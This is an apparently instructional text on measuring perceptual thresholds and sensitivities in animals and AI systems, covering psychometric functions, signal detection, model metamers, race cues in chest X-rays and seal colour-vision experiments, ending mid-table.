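The simplest plan is to choose the sizes of the differences in advance and give the same number of trials at each, in mixed order. A typical experiment has 4 to 10 sizes with 20 to 100 trials at each, according to Wichmann and Hill's *The psychometric function II*. The smallest difference should leave the subject guessing and the largest should be easy, so the experimenter needs a rough idea of the threshold beforehand.

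When trials are slow, it makes sense to let the subject's answers decide which stimulus to test next. *Olfactory Sensitivity for Six Predator Odorants* did this in coarse steps with mice that had learned to lick for an odour but not for plain solvent. The researchers started at one part per million and diluted the odour tenfold after each set of 40 trials, until the mouse could no longer tell it from the solvent. They then tested a concentration between the last success and the first failure.

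A *staircase* adjusts the difference every few trials. One common rule makes it smaller after two correct answers in a row and larger after any wrong answer. If the subject is correct with probability p, it gets two in a row right with probability p². The staircase is equally likely to move up or down when p² = 0.5, so it settles around the difference at which the subject scores √0.5, or about 71%. Requiring three correct answers in a row raises this score to about 79%.

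A staircase spends most of its trials near one point, which is efficient for finding a threshold but reveals little about performance elsewhere. Kuss (2005) advises against using such trials to estimate the whole curve. Fixed levels are usually better for a simulated agent, because extra trials take little time or effort. They also show whether performance improves steadily as the difference grows, which the staircase method relies on. For example, shrinking an image can erase stripes of one width but leave slightly narrower ones visible, and a staircase could get stuck at the erased width.

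### The psychometric function

The *psychometric function* is the curve relating the size of the difference, x, to the proportion of correct responses, ψ:

ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ)F(x)

F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 as the difference grows. The *guessing rate*, γ, is the score when the subject can't detect the difference, which is 0.5 in a forced choice between two stimuli. The *lapse rate*, λ, is the proportion of answers that are still wrong however large the difference is, so the score levels off at 1 − λ. A computer program finds the parameter values that make the observed answers most probable.

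Experimenters often assume that λ is zero, but *The psychometric function I*, by Wichmann and Hill, shows that this can badly distort the fitted slope. In their example, an observer completes six blocks of 50 trials and gets every trial at the largest difference right except the last, when a blink leads to a wrong guess. The score for that block falls only from 100% to 98%. But a curve that must reach 100% can fit the error only by rising more slowly, and its slope drops from 1.05 to 0.56. When the program can also adjust λ, it estimates a lapse rate of 1.4% and the slope hardly changes. Wichmann and Hill limit λ to between 0 and 6%, because a trained observer who lapses more often probably needs to be encouraged or replaced.

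Animals may need a higher limit on the lapse rate. *Colour vision and background adaptation in a passerine bird, the zebra finch* allowed rates of up to 25%. AI agents can lapse too, because those trained by reward often take random actions to explore, and some continue to do so during testing. If an agent picks a card at random on 4% of trials, it gets half of those wrong, so λ is 2%. Animals may do something similar, as *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* argues. The paper also warns that errors on the easiest stimuli tested aren't necessarily lapses, since even those stimuli may be too hard. It counts as lapses only the errors that would remain however large the difference between the stimuli.

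### Which score counts as the threshold

The threshold is now a convention. With two alternatives, it is usually the difference that gives 75% correct, halfway between guessing and a perfect score. A subject can still score above chance on differences well below the threshold. The National Academies' *Detection Sensitivity and Response Bias* explains that experiments didn't support the classical theory, which held that such differences have no effect on the subject.

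Some animal researchers instead use the lowest score that is significantly better than chance. The zebra finch study set its threshold at 66.7% correct because that was significant with 30 trials. *Supersensitive detection and discrimination of enantiomers by dorsal olfactory receptors* gave mice 108 trials at each concentration and set the threshold at 59.43%. The threshold therefore depends on the number of trials as well as on the animal. Under the rule used for the mice, the threshold is roughly 50% plus 98/√n percentage points, where n is the number of trials.

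That is tolerable when every animal does about a hundred trials, but not for a simulated agent. With a million trials the required score would be 50.1%, and the experimenter could keep lowering the agent's "threshold" by running more trials. A fixed level such as 75% avoids this, because extra trials make the estimate more precise without changing what it measures.

### Separating sensitivity from bias

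In a go/no-go test, percentage correct mixes the ability to tell two stimuli apart with the readiness to respond. A *hit* is a response to the rewarded stimulus, and a *false alarm* is a response to the unrewarded one. *Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", combines the two rates:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, and z(0.84) is about 1 because 84% of the area under the curve lies to the left of the point one standard deviation above the mean. The theory is that each stimulus produces an internal response that varies from trial to trial, and the subject acts when the response exceeds some cut-off. The distance between the average responses to the two stimuli, in standard deviations, is d′.

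An agent with 80% hits and 30% false alarms has a d′ of 0.84 − (−0.52), or about 1.37. Its bias is the position of the cut-off:

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

A c of zero means the subject has no leaning, and a negative c means it leans towards responding. This agent's c is about −0.16. The mouse described earlier, which licked on 95% of rewarded trials and 60% of unrewarded ones, has a d′ of 1.39 and a c of −0.95. If the two kinds of trial are equally common, the agent gets 75% right and the mouse 67.5%. They are almost equally sensitive, but the mouse scores lower because it is much readier to respond.

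The National Academies list three things that move the cut-off: the instructions, how often each kind of trial occurs, and the gains and losses from each outcome. The other two can still affect an agent that can't follow instructions. If a correct press earns 1 point in training and a wrong press loses 0.1, the agent will probably learn to press at almost everything.

A choice between two stimuli shown together largely avoids this problem because, as UNSW's *Alternative designs* explains, the subject only has to compare two internal responses and pick the larger. Suppose one response is higher by d′ on average, and each has a standard deviation of 1. The difference between them then averages d′ and has a standard deviation of √2. The subject is correct whenever that difference is above zero, which gives

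proportion correct = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. A score of 75% therefore means a d′ of √2 × 0.674, or about 0.95. In a go/no-go test, the same 75% took a d′ of 1.37, so percentages from the two kinds of test aren't comparable.

A bias towards one side can still distort a two-alternative score. Suppose an agent goes left on 95% of trials when the correct card is on the left, and on 40% when it is on the right. It scores 77.5%, and the formula above gives a d′ of 1.07. Taking the difference between the z-values of the two "left" rates and dividing it by √2 gives 1.34, which is a better estimate because it accounts for the bias.

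Perfect scores, which are common with AI systems, cause a different problem because z(1) is infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to each response count and 1 to each number of trials, which turns 200 hits out of 200 into 99.75%. The resulting d′ depends on the number of trials, so it is better to test smaller differences until the agent makes some mistakes.

Untrained responses often can't be scored as right or wrong, but an experimenter can still fit a curve to them. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) fitted such curves for people and vision models, using images that ranged from a duck to a rabbit. The curve shows the proportion of "rabbit" responses across this range. The point where responses split evenly shows any bias towards one animal, and the steepness of the curve there measures sensitivity.

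### From a table of choices to a threshold

Suppose an agent has learned to choose a bluish card over a grey one. In the bluish card, the blue channel is x levels higher than the red and green channels. Brightness, position and background vary as in the grey-card set. The agent completes 200 trials at each of seven values of x, and every trial uses a different scene. The results in this table are invented.

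| Difference in blue (levels) | Correct out of 200 | Score | 95% interval | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 48.5% | 42–55% | 51% |
| 2 | 109 | 54.5% | 48–61% | 53% |
| 4 | 122 | 61.0% | 54–67% | 59% |
| 8 | 143 | 71.5% | 65–77% | 74% |
| 16 | 178 | 89.0% | 84–93% | 88% |
| 32 | 192 | 96.0% | 92–98% | 96% |
| 64 | 195 | 97.5% | 94–99% | 98% |

The levels double each time, so fitting the curve to the logarithm of the difference is convenient. With a logistic curve for F, the best fit has a lapse rate of about 1.5% and crosses 75% at a difference of about 8.5 levels, which is the threshold. The fitted score at each level lies within the interval for the observed score, so the curve describes the data reasonably well.

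Wichmann and Hill recommend estimating the threshold's uncertainty with a *bootstrap*. A computer simulates the whole experiment about two thousand times, using the fitted curve to generate the choices, and finds the threshold in each simulation. The middle 95% of those thresholds give the interval, which here runs from about 7 to 10 levels. Halving its width would take about four times as many trials.

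Animal thresholds are often less certain. *Brightness Discrimination in Budgerigars (Melopsittacus undulatus)* pooled the choices of three birds and found a contrast threshold of 0.09, where contrast is the difference between two brightnesses divided by their sum. The 68% limits were 0.07 and 0.13, and a 95% interval would be about twice as wide.

The agent's score at a difference of 2 levels is not significantly above chance. The curve suggests a true score of about 53%, and the experimenter would need about 1,700 trials to have an 80% chance of showing that an agent with that score does better than guessing. With 200 trials, the experimenter can't tell whether the agent registers such a small difference.

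### What counts as a trial

A person shown the same faint blue card twice may pick it once and miss it once, because the nervous system is noisy. Rafiei, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024), in *The neural network RTNet exhibits the signatures of human perceptual decision-making*, point out that convolutional networks, a common type of image network, are deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output. If the experimenter used only one scene at each level, a deterministic agent would score either 0% or 100% at that level.

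The smooth curve in the invented table therefore comes from differences between the scenes. At 8 levels, the agent chose correctly in 143 scenes and wrongly in 57, and it would make the same 57 mistakes if tested on those scenes again. Its threshold and d′ describe how it performs on that set of scenes. If the backgrounds varied more, the threshold would probably rise even though the agent hadn't changed. A report should state the range of background variation beside the threshold, and a comparison between two agents should use the same scenes for both.

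Athreya and Malladi (2026) handled this well in *More Accurate, Less Human*, which compared 45 vision models with people. The models' answers were deterministic, so the researchers calculated uncertainty by resampling the stimuli 1,000 times for each interval. They also shuffled the positions of the options. One task used 80 silhouettes of objects, and learning more about a model from that task would have required adding silhouettes.

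Varied trials can still be too similar to count separately. Suppose the 200 trials at one level come from 20 backgrounds, with 10 card positions on each. If the background mostly determines the answer, the experiment contains little more than 20 observations. A standard formula for the effective number of trials is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of trials per background and ρ measures how strongly answers on the same background agree, from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.5, the 200 trials are worth about 36. The experimenter can use a new background for every trial, or resample whole backgrounds when calculating the interval.

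If an agent has a memory, one trial can also affect its response on the next. In *CogArena*, Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on ten behavioural experiments in a web browser and allowed for this effect in many of their tests. Their effective number of trials is n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), where ρ is now the correlation between one response and the next. For example, 200 trials with a correlation of 0.3 count as about 108 independent trials. Restoring a saved copy of the agent before each trial removes the effect, but this is unsuitable if the memory is part of what the experimenter wants to test.

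Fernandez and colleagues also label a test "untestable", rather than failed, when even a perfect score couldn't have been significant. With two alternatives, a system that guesses gets four out of four right 6% of the time, so a test needs at least five trials to reach the usual 5% level.

Too many trials can also mislead. An agent that gets 502,000 of a million varied trials right is almost certainly doing better than chance, but its d′ is only about 0.007. Slight compression artefacts in a few hundred scenes could produce this result, as could a real but useless sensitivity to the colour. The experimenter should decide before the test how large an effect would matter, and report the effect size along with its significance.

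If a deterministic agent has completed all 1,005 combinations of grey level and brightness in the grey-card set, with the other properties fixed, its score for that set is exact and has no sampling error. Uncertainty arises only when the experimenter draws conclusions about scenes outside the set.

### What a chance score rules out

A score of 50 out of 100 is consistent with guessing, but also with a true score anywhere from about 40% to 60%. A true score of 60% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.36, which is weak discrimination but could matter in a system that makes thousands of decisions a day.

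No number of trials can prove that the true score is exactly 50%, but the experimenter can state an *upper bound*, the highest true score that is plausible given the data. For 50 correct choices out of 100, the 95% upper bound is about 59%. For 5,000 out of 10,000, it is about 50.8%, which corresponds to a d′ of 0.03. In the invented table, the agent got 97 of 200 right at a difference of one level, so the experimenter could report with 95% confidence that its true score for that difference, on scenes of this kind, is below 55%.

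It helps to choose the bound before the test. Suppose the experimenter treats any score below 55% as negligible. If the agent scores exactly 50%, about 270 trials are enough to bring the upper bound down to 55%. But a guessing agent will score slightly above 50% half the time, so the experimenter needs about 620 trials for an 80% chance of getting the bound that low.

An agent that discriminates perfectly can also average 50%. If it always picks the blue card in front of a dark wall and the grey card in front of a light wall, it will score 50% when the two walls are equally common. Scoring the trials for each wall separately would reveal this. A score reliably below 50% is evidence of discrimination too, because an agent that couldn't tell the cards apart could not consistently choose the wrong one.

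### Curves for image classifiers

Researchers have fitted or drawn such curves for artificial networks for at least a decade. In *PsyPhy*, RichardWebster, Anthony and Scheirer (2016) did so for five image classifiers, including AlexNet and two versions of VGG, to measure how far an image could be blurred, rotated or reduced in contrast before a network stopped recognising the object.

For each class of object, the researchers started with the image that the network classified correctly with the highest score. They then altered it in 200 steps, which were smallest near the original. For the photographs, each type of change produced 201 images per class for 1,000 classes, or about a million images across the five networks. They also rendered 40 objects in three dimensions, which let them control size and angle exactly.

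In one task, a forced choice, the network received a sample image, a matching image and one that didn't match. RichardWebster and colleagues counted the image whose activations in the last feature layer correlated better with the sample's as the network's choice. When they shrank the rendered objects to 20% of their original size, the accuracy of all five networks fell to about 60% or lower, although a person could still see the shapes clearly. In the other task, the networks had to name the right class out of 1,000. Increasing the contrast quickly reduced their accuracy, but decreasing the contrast had little effect until it was very low.

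These networks are now of historical interest, but the experiment shows why a curve is more useful than an average score, which would have hidden the sudden failure with small objects. However, each point for the rendered objects comes from 40 trials, one per object, so its margin of error is up to about 15 percentage points. RichardWebster and colleagues reduced the noise by smoothing the curves over 15 neighbouring levels, but they didn't fit a psychometric function or calculate thresholds.

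They also tried making a network less predictable by randomly switching off half the neurons in two layers of AlexNet. Five runs with different random choices gave similar curves, but in more than half the comparisons between two runs, the curves differed by over 10 percentage points at some point. Random switching provides variation from trial to trial, but it also alters the system, so a threshold measured this way describes the altered network.

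The comparison with people used much less data. Twenty-four participants each had five trials per type of change, all at a single level. In the naming task they chose from three classes, while the networks chose from 1,000. People and networks performed similarly in only two of the eleven experiments, but testing people at one level couldn't show how far apart the human and network thresholds were.

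### Simulated participants and scatterplots

*Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (August 2026), the scatterplot study mentioned earlier for its 100 virtual participants, compared thresholds directly. It copied a human experiment in which people saw two scatterplots side by side and chose the one with the stronger correlation, measured from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect straight line.

The artificial subject was a simple linear classifier added to an existing model of early human vision. The vision model reduced each picture to about 1,000 statistics, such as how strongly edges of each orientation appeared at each scale. The classifier received the differences between the two pictures' statistics and learned to identify which picture showed the stronger correlation. It was trained only on the true answers, without any human judgements.

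One scatterplot in each pair had a base correlation of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8, and the other could have any value from 0 to 1. Each virtual participant judged 400 new pairs at each base correlation, for a total of 240,000 test trials. The researchers fitted a psychometric function to each participant's answers at each base and defined the threshold as the difference in correlation at which the curve reached 75% correct. The original human study defined thresholds differently, so they refitted the people's answers with the same type of curve to avoid mistaking a difference in method for a difference in perception.

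The classifier's thresholds fell within or right beside the 95% intervals for people at all six base correlations. Around a correlation of 0.4, two scatterplots had to differ in correlation by about 0.1 to be told apart. Both the classifier's and people's thresholds became smaller as the base correlation increased. This is stronger evidence of similarity than equal average scores would be, because the classifier could have differed from people at any of the six correlations.

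The virtual participants were all the same classifier, so the spread in their thresholds reflects only the effect of the pictures. Human thresholds varied more because people also differ from one another, and the paper claims a close match only for the average threshold.

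## Finding which kinds of difference a system is sensitive to

A threshold describes one kind of difference, such as how much bluer one card must be than another for a system to tell them apart. A system may respond to many kinds, and testing every pair becomes impractical as the number of stimuli grows, since 20 stimuli make 190 pairs and 200 make 19,900. Vision scientists have long drawn broader conclusions from far fewer tests, often by looking for pairs that an animal confuses.

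### Counting receptor types with coloured lamps

An animal that compares three types of colour receptor reduces any light to three numbers. An experimenter can adjust the brightness of three coloured lamps until their mixture produces the same three numbers as another light, and the animal then can't tell the two apart. Two lamps usually aren't enough, because there are three numbers to match and only two brightnesses to adjust. In *colour matching*, the experimenter finds the smallest number of lamps that can match any colour. This equals the number of receptor types the animal uses for colour vision, so the experimenter can count them without examining the eye. Sometimes a match requires a negative amount of light from one lamp, and the experimenter adds that lamp's light to the colour being matched instead.

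Kelber and colleagues report that matching experiments gave a count of three receptor types for honeybees and four for goldfish and pigeons. The search is already laborious with four types, so the goldfish researchers split it into two steps. They matched white light without ultraviolet using three lamps, then showed that goldfish could tell this white from white that included ultraviolet. Kelber and colleagues consider the method unrealistic for butterflies with five types and impossible for a mantis shrimp with twelve. The count can be lower than the number of receptor types in the eye, because an animal's behaviour may not depend on all of them.

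There is a simpler test for two-receptor vision. An animal with two receptor types confuses white light with light of one wavelength, called its *neutral point*, which was about 485 nanometres for the wallabies. An experimenter can find it by testing whether the animal can tell white from one wavelength after another, while varying the brightness.

### Peaks and dips

Threshold curves can also help show which receptors an animal has. The experimenter finds the faintest light of each wavelength that the animal can detect against a white or grey background, and plots sensitivity as one divided by that intensity. The curve tends to peak where a receptor is most sensitive. A second curve plots the smallest change in wavelength that the animal can detect. It tends to dip midway between two receptors' peaks, where a small change in wavelength raises one receptor's signal and lowers the other's.

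Honeybees have three peaks and two dips, as expected from three receptor types. Goldfish and turtles have four peaks and three dips, which led researchers to infer a fourth receptor type before anyone had recorded from it. Others had already noticed the goldfish's ultraviolet peak but attributed it to the three known pigments, which also absorb some ultraviolet. This absorption could explain an extra peak, but less easily an extra dip.

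The goldfish's behavioural peaks are narrower than its receptors' sensitivity curves, which suggests that its nervous system subtracts one receptor's signal from another's.

Sensitivity curves and matching experiments could be useful for an AI system with many input channels. Suppose an encoder for satellite images receives 12 wavelength bands. The experimenter already knows the bands, so there are no receptors to discover, but a sensitivity curve would show which bands the encoder largely ignores. Matching experiments would show how many independent combinations of bands affect its output.

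### Turning choices into a map

In an experiment that Backhaus published in 1991, bees learned one colour and then chose among several similar ones. Backhaus assumed that the choices depended on distances in an unknown colour space. He used *multidimensional scaling*, a technique that arranges points so that the distances between them fit the data as closely as possible. Describing the bees' choices took two scales, which Kelber and colleagues give as

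A = −9.86S + 7.70M + 2.16L

B = −5.17S + 20.25M − 15.08L

Here S, M and L are the excitations of the bee's short-, medium- and long-wavelength receptors. The distance between two colours is their absolute difference on A plus their absolute difference on B. The weights in each equation add to zero, so raising all three excitations by the same amount changes neither A nor B. Brightness therefore has little effect on a colour's position on the map, which fits von Frisch's failure to teach bees to tell greys apart.

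A map of colour differences that fits one behaviour may not fit another. A single scale describes which colours female *Papilio aegeus* butterflies prefer when choosing where to lay eggs, although it combines signals from three receptor types. Two colours with the same value on that scale should be equally attractive for egg-laying, even if the butterfly can tell them apart during other behaviours.

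### Similar smells that an animal can tell apart

People would score 100% in a discrimination test both for red against orange and for red against blue, yet red looks more like orange than like blue. Distances based on thresholds don't measure how alike two stimuli seem once the subject can always tell them apart.

Measuring similarity requires another kind of test. Cleland, Narla and Boudadi (2009), in *Multiple learning parameters differentially regulate olfactory generalization*, taught mice to dig in scented sand for a sugar pellet. They then offered sand with a different scent and no pellet, and timed how long each mouse dug before giving up. The test odours came from series of similar molecules, such as acids whose carbon chains grow by one atom at a time, with an unrelated odour as a control. Extending a learned response to a new stimulus is called *generalisation*. A mouse that digs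 in sand scented with a different acid may smell the difference and still expect sugar.

Earlier work found that generalisation declines exponentially with the distance between stimuli, so researchers can convert digging times into distances. If a mouse digs for 20 seconds at the trained odour, 10 at its neighbour and 5 at the next, the two steps between odours are the same size, because each halves the time. This assumes that the mouse wouldn't dig at all for an unrelated smell.

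However, the width of the curve depends on the training, so it isn't a fixed property of the mouse's nose. Cleland and colleagues gave mice 3, 6 or 12 rewarded trials, and more trials made the mice more selective. So did a stronger odour or a more sugary pellet.

An experimenter can run this test on an agent by rewarding it for approaching one card, then freezing its weights and recording how often it approaches other cards. Comparing two kinds of change in the same agent is safer than interpreting how quickly approaches fall off for either one alone. If approaches fall off quickly as the colour changes and slowly as the size changes, the agent has learned to rely more on colour in this task, though it may still be able to distinguish the sizes.

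### Predicting sensitivity from a network's equations

With access to a network's weights, an experimenter can calculate which small changes to an input will alter its activations most. Suppose a very simple encoder turns a card's red, green and blue values into two outputs:

y₁ = (R + G + B)/3

y₂ = 2(B − R)

Raising blue by 3 changes the outputs by 1 and 6, a straight-line distance of about 6.1. Raising green by 3 changes them by 1 and 0, a distance of 1, so the encoder should be about six times as sensitive to the blue change. Raising red and blue by 1 each and lowering green by 2 changes neither output, so the encoder can't register it. Any encoder like this with three inputs and two outputs has such a combination, for the same reason that an animal with two receptor types confuses lights that an animal with three can tell apart.

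For a large network, a computer puts these rates of change into a table, J, with a row for each output and a column for each input. A small change ε then moves the activations by a distance of

√(εᵀMε), where M = JᵀJ

Standard algebra gives the directions in which this distance is largest and smallest.

The calculation so far treats every output as equally reliable. *Comparing neural models using their perceptual discriminability predictions* (Zhou, Chun and colleagues, 2023) also covers systems whose responses vary, using M = JᵀΣ⁻¹J, where Σ describes the variation. A deterministic network has no such noise, but the variation caused by changing the background can be used instead. Suppose that changing the background makes y₁ vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 and y₂ with one of 12, independently of each other. Weighting each output by its reliability then gives a d′ of about 2.1 for the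 blue change and 2.0 for the green, so the encoder's apparent greater sensitivity to blue almost disappears. This correction also helps with the earlier problem of irrelevant changes swamping a small but consistent difference between embeddings.

Zhou and colleagues wanted to know which of two models better predicts human vision. They estimated that measuring a person's sensitivity to every kind of change in one image of 100 by 100 pixels would take about 10,000 hours. Instead, they calculated the two changes on which the models disagree most, then asked people which was easier to notice. They compared two networks that compress and redraw handwritten digits, one trained with a penalty that encourages sparse weights and the other with a penalty that encourages smooth weights. Two people judged 200 images. One person's answers favoured the first network on 78% of the images, and the other's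 did on 80%.

The researchers also compared two models of human colour vision against thresholds published by David MacAdam in 1942, which took 25,000 trials per observer to measure. The models differed only in how they treated noise in the receptors. Each made wrong predictions in some regions of colour space, and a model that combined both kinds of noise fitted better than either. Choosing between the original two models for a new observer would take only 25 trials.

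In *A Metric for Three-Dimensional Color Discrimination Derived from V1 Population Fisher Information*, Menke (2026) builds a similar formula for human vision from the properties of cells in the visual system. With 17 adjustable parameters, it fits four sets of human data, covering 96 conditions, reasonably well. But Menke fitted the parameters to the same data, so the fit doesn't yet show how well the formula predicts new measurements.

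A prediction of this kind is a good guide to what to test next in an AI system. It holds only for small changes around one input, so the experimenter has to repeat it for many inputs. The change with the largest effect may also be a faint speckle that would never occur in practice.

### Inputs that a network treats as the same

Two lights that differ physically but look identical are *metamers*. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made the equivalent for artificial networks. They started with random noise and adjusted it repeatedly to bring its activations at a chosen stage of a network closer to those of a natural image, without changing the network's weights. They kept a result only if its activations matched the natural image's far better than the activations of two random images match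 each other, and if the network put both in the same class.

Information flows in one direction in these networks, so later stages can't recover a difference that an earlier stage has discarded. A metamer made at a given stage therefore differs from the original in ways that neither that stage nor any later one can detect. The experimenter doesn't need to guess beforehand what those differences are.

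People then sorted the metamers of ten vision networks into 16 categories. They recognised many of the metamers made from early stages, but their accuracy fell to near chance for the last stages, where many metamers looked like noise. The networks still classified these images as reliably as the originals. The result was similar for two speech-recognition networks, when people listened to the metamers and tried to identify each as one of 793 words. Metamers from networks trained without labels were no easier to recognise, so labelled training can't be the whole explanation.

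Feather and colleagues asked people to name the object rather than judge whether two images were identical. The stricter test would have been unfair, because people can notice differences that have nothing to do with recognising an object, and a network that ignored only those differences would have failed.

*Adversarial training*, in which a network is trained on images with small alterations designed to make it fail, made metamers easier to recognise, though still harder than natural images. Smoothing signals before the network shrank them also helped, mainly at the middle stages. The smoothing prevents the false patterns that crude shrinking creates.

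Other networks mostly failed to recognise a standard network's late-stage metamers too. Each network seems to ignore some differences that other networks detect and that the task doesn't require it to ignore. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this interpretation. It reports that *ensemble metamers*, which match the activations of several networks at once, are easier for people to recognise. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) extends the method beyond sights and sounds to networks that process graphs, which are sets of points joined by links.

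A network might still be able to discriminate an input from its metamer. The computer matches their activations closely but not perfectly, and a classifier trained on the activations might detect the remaining difference. An experimenter who wants to claim that a difference is lost should test for it directly. A recognisable metamer is also weak evidence of what a network can recognise, since a network that simply copied its input would produce perfectly recognisable metamers without being able to recognise anything.

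### A sensitivity nobody had thought to test

Metamers are good for finding differences that people notice but a network is insensitive to. It is harder to find differences that a network uses but people can't see. The classic example in animals is ultraviolet light, which researchers easily forget about, as the unnoticed glow of quinine in bee experiments shows. Researchers can at least test the spectrum one wavelength at a time, but there is no complete list of the countless ways images can differ.

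In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks that could predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, although radiologists generally believed that these images don't reveal it. The researchers treated race as a social category, not a biological one. They scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member of a group gets a higher score for belonging to it than a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. For Black patients, the networks reached 0.94 to 0.99 on X-rays from the collections they had trained on, and 0.96 to 0.98 on other collections.

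The researchers then tested possible explanations one by one.

| Information or image given to the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index only | 0.52–0.55 |
| Disease labels only | 0.57–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| X-rays with the brightest areas, such as bone, clipped | 0.94–0.96 |
| X-rays, after training on a set with equal rates of disease | 0.75 |

None of the first three comes close to the networks' scores on the X-rays. The last result is harder to dismiss. Either patterns of disease helped the networks, or balancing the set left them with less useful training data. The researchers also couldn't confirm that clipping removed all the bone, which weakens that test.

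Damaging the images didn't isolate the cue either. Networks still did well on X-rays filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays. In most cases, the networks did nearly as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole. They beat chance even at a resolution of 4 by 4 pixels.

Later studies offered several partial explanations. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, discarded the structure of each image and kept only the number of pixels in each shade of grey. A model could still predict race from these counts, so at least some of the information doesn't depend on shapes in the image.

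*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) found that the way hospitals take X-rays also affects AI predictions of race. One factor is whether the beam passes through the patient from front to back or from back to front. In the data for *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), 76% of White patients' images were front to back, compared with 69% of Black patients'. Experts in that study also described the changes in images generated to raise or lower a classifier's score. As the score for Black patients rose, the bones became more conspicuous and the collarbones sat lower. The experts warned that social factors and differences in care might confound some of their findings.

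For heart ultrasound, by contrast, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks predicted age and sex well from videos, but predicted race less accurately and didn't transfer well between institutions. The researchers traced the race predictions to known confounders. For chest X-rays, the most likely explanation now seems to be a combination of cues, many of them from the way staff took the image, though no study has explained the full score.

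All of these networks had been trained to predict race, so their success shows that the information is available but not that a diagnostic network uses it. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, trained a network to diagnose disease, froze its encoder and trained a small classifier to predict race from the encoder's output. The AUC was only 0.64 on the original collection and 0.62 on another. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the researchers used different patient groups and took several precautions against bias, but they suggest that diagnostic training preserves much less of the information. Cropping the X-rays to the lungs lowered the AUC on the second collection to 0.59 with little loss of diagnostic accuracy.

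A trace of race may be readable but have no effect on a diagnosis. Researchers disagree about how often it has an effect. In *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Trafton reports on MIT research suggesting that models use demographic traits as shortcuts. Sutariya and Petersen cite work by Ben Glocker and colleagues that found little sign of this in networks trained to diagnose disease.

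### Hand-made lists and automated searches

Gichoya and colleagues found the sensitivity by training models on a label that hospitals happened to record, then tried to explain it by testing a hand-made list of possible cues. A list is easy to interpret, and the experimenter can measure a threshold for each cue. But it can't include a cue that nobody has thought of, and testing cues separately can miss sensitivity to a combination of them.

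Automated searches can suggest new items. *RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that compares two large sets of X-rays and describes the differences in words. It proposes differences from small samples, ranks them on the full sets, then looks again at the relevant parts of the images. Its first answer scored 47% on 57 pairs of sets with known differences, and 23% on the hardest pairs.

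Shen and colleagues used it on X-rays that a classifier had confidently labelled as White or Asian. It mostly reported medical devices, such as ports and breathing tubes, for White patients and normal-looking lungs for Asian patients. They concluded that the classifier relied largely on non-biological cues. They may be right, but the search only shows how the two sets differ, not which difference the classifier used. A more direct test would be to edit a port out of an image and check whether the classifier's answer changes.

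Each way of looking has its own blind spot:

| Method | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made list | How sensitive the system is to each listed property | Unlisted properties and many combinations |
| Classifier trained on recorded labels | Any learnable trace of the label | Anything nobody recorded, and which cue carries the trace |
| Local sensitivity | The small changes that most affect activations | Effects that appear only with large changes |
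| Metamers | Differences that a stage of the network discards | Differences that the network uses but people can't see |
| Pairs on which two systems disagree | Sensitivities that only one system has | Sensitivities and blind spots that both share |
| Descriptions of two sets of images | Differences that have a name | Subtle patterns that are hard to put into words |

For a game-playing agent, the experimenter could start with the information recorded with the frames, such as the game's version, the graphics settings and the compression software. The experimenter can train a small classifier to predict each of these properties from the agent's activations. If the experimenter tests 100 properties unrelated to the activations, about five will pass at the usual 5% level by chance, so any that pass need a second test on new frames. The experimenter can then make pairs of frames that differ only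 in one of the remaining properties, and measure the agent's threshold for it.

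## Deciding what a pass or a failure means

A score well above chance shows that something guided the subject's choices, but the experimenter still has to work out what. A score at chance is harder to interpret, because a subject can fail for several reasons besides being unable to tell the stimuli apart. *Why do seals have cones?* (Scholtyssek, Kelber and Dehnhardt, 2014) dealt with both problems in experiments on two harbour seals in Rostock, Germany.

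Most land mammals have two types of cone, the receptors used for vision in bright light. Every seal species examined so far has only one type, plus rods for dim light. Seals should therefore be colour-blind, unless they can compare signals from their cones and rods. But in earlier experiments, seals and sea lions had apparently told colours from greys.

### A seal that used brightness

Nick, a 12-year-old male, saw a blue disc and a green disc side by side and got a herring for touching the target under the blue one. The experimenter stood behind a black screen and watched in a mirror to avoid giving him hints. Blue was brighter than green in half of the pairs and darker in the other half. Nick guessed for 20 sessions, then improved, and in sessions 31 to 37 he chose blue on 70.8% of 192 trials, which is very unlikely to be luck.

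Scholtyssek and colleagues then scored the two kinds of pair separately. Nick, the seal, chose blue 90% of the time when it was brighter and 51% of the time when it was darker. A seal that recognised blue should have done well on both.

The scores also suggest which receptors Nick was using. Rods respond best to blue-green light and the seal's cones to yellow-green, so the researchers calculated the contrast in each pair twice, once for each receptor. When blue was brighter, the discs differed by 79% to 98% for the rods. When blue was darker, they differed by only 20% to 40% for the rods but by 81% to 100% for the cones. If Nick had judged brightness with his cones, green would have looked far brighter in the pairs where blue was darker, and he should have picked it nearly every time.

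The researchers next introduced ten new pairs, all with a contrast of about 70% for the rods. Nick's score for choosing blue immediately fell to chance, because he chose the brighter disc whatever its colour. The table compares his choices with those expected under each strategy.

| Pairs | Using colour | Using brightness to the rods | Using brightness to the cones | Nick's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
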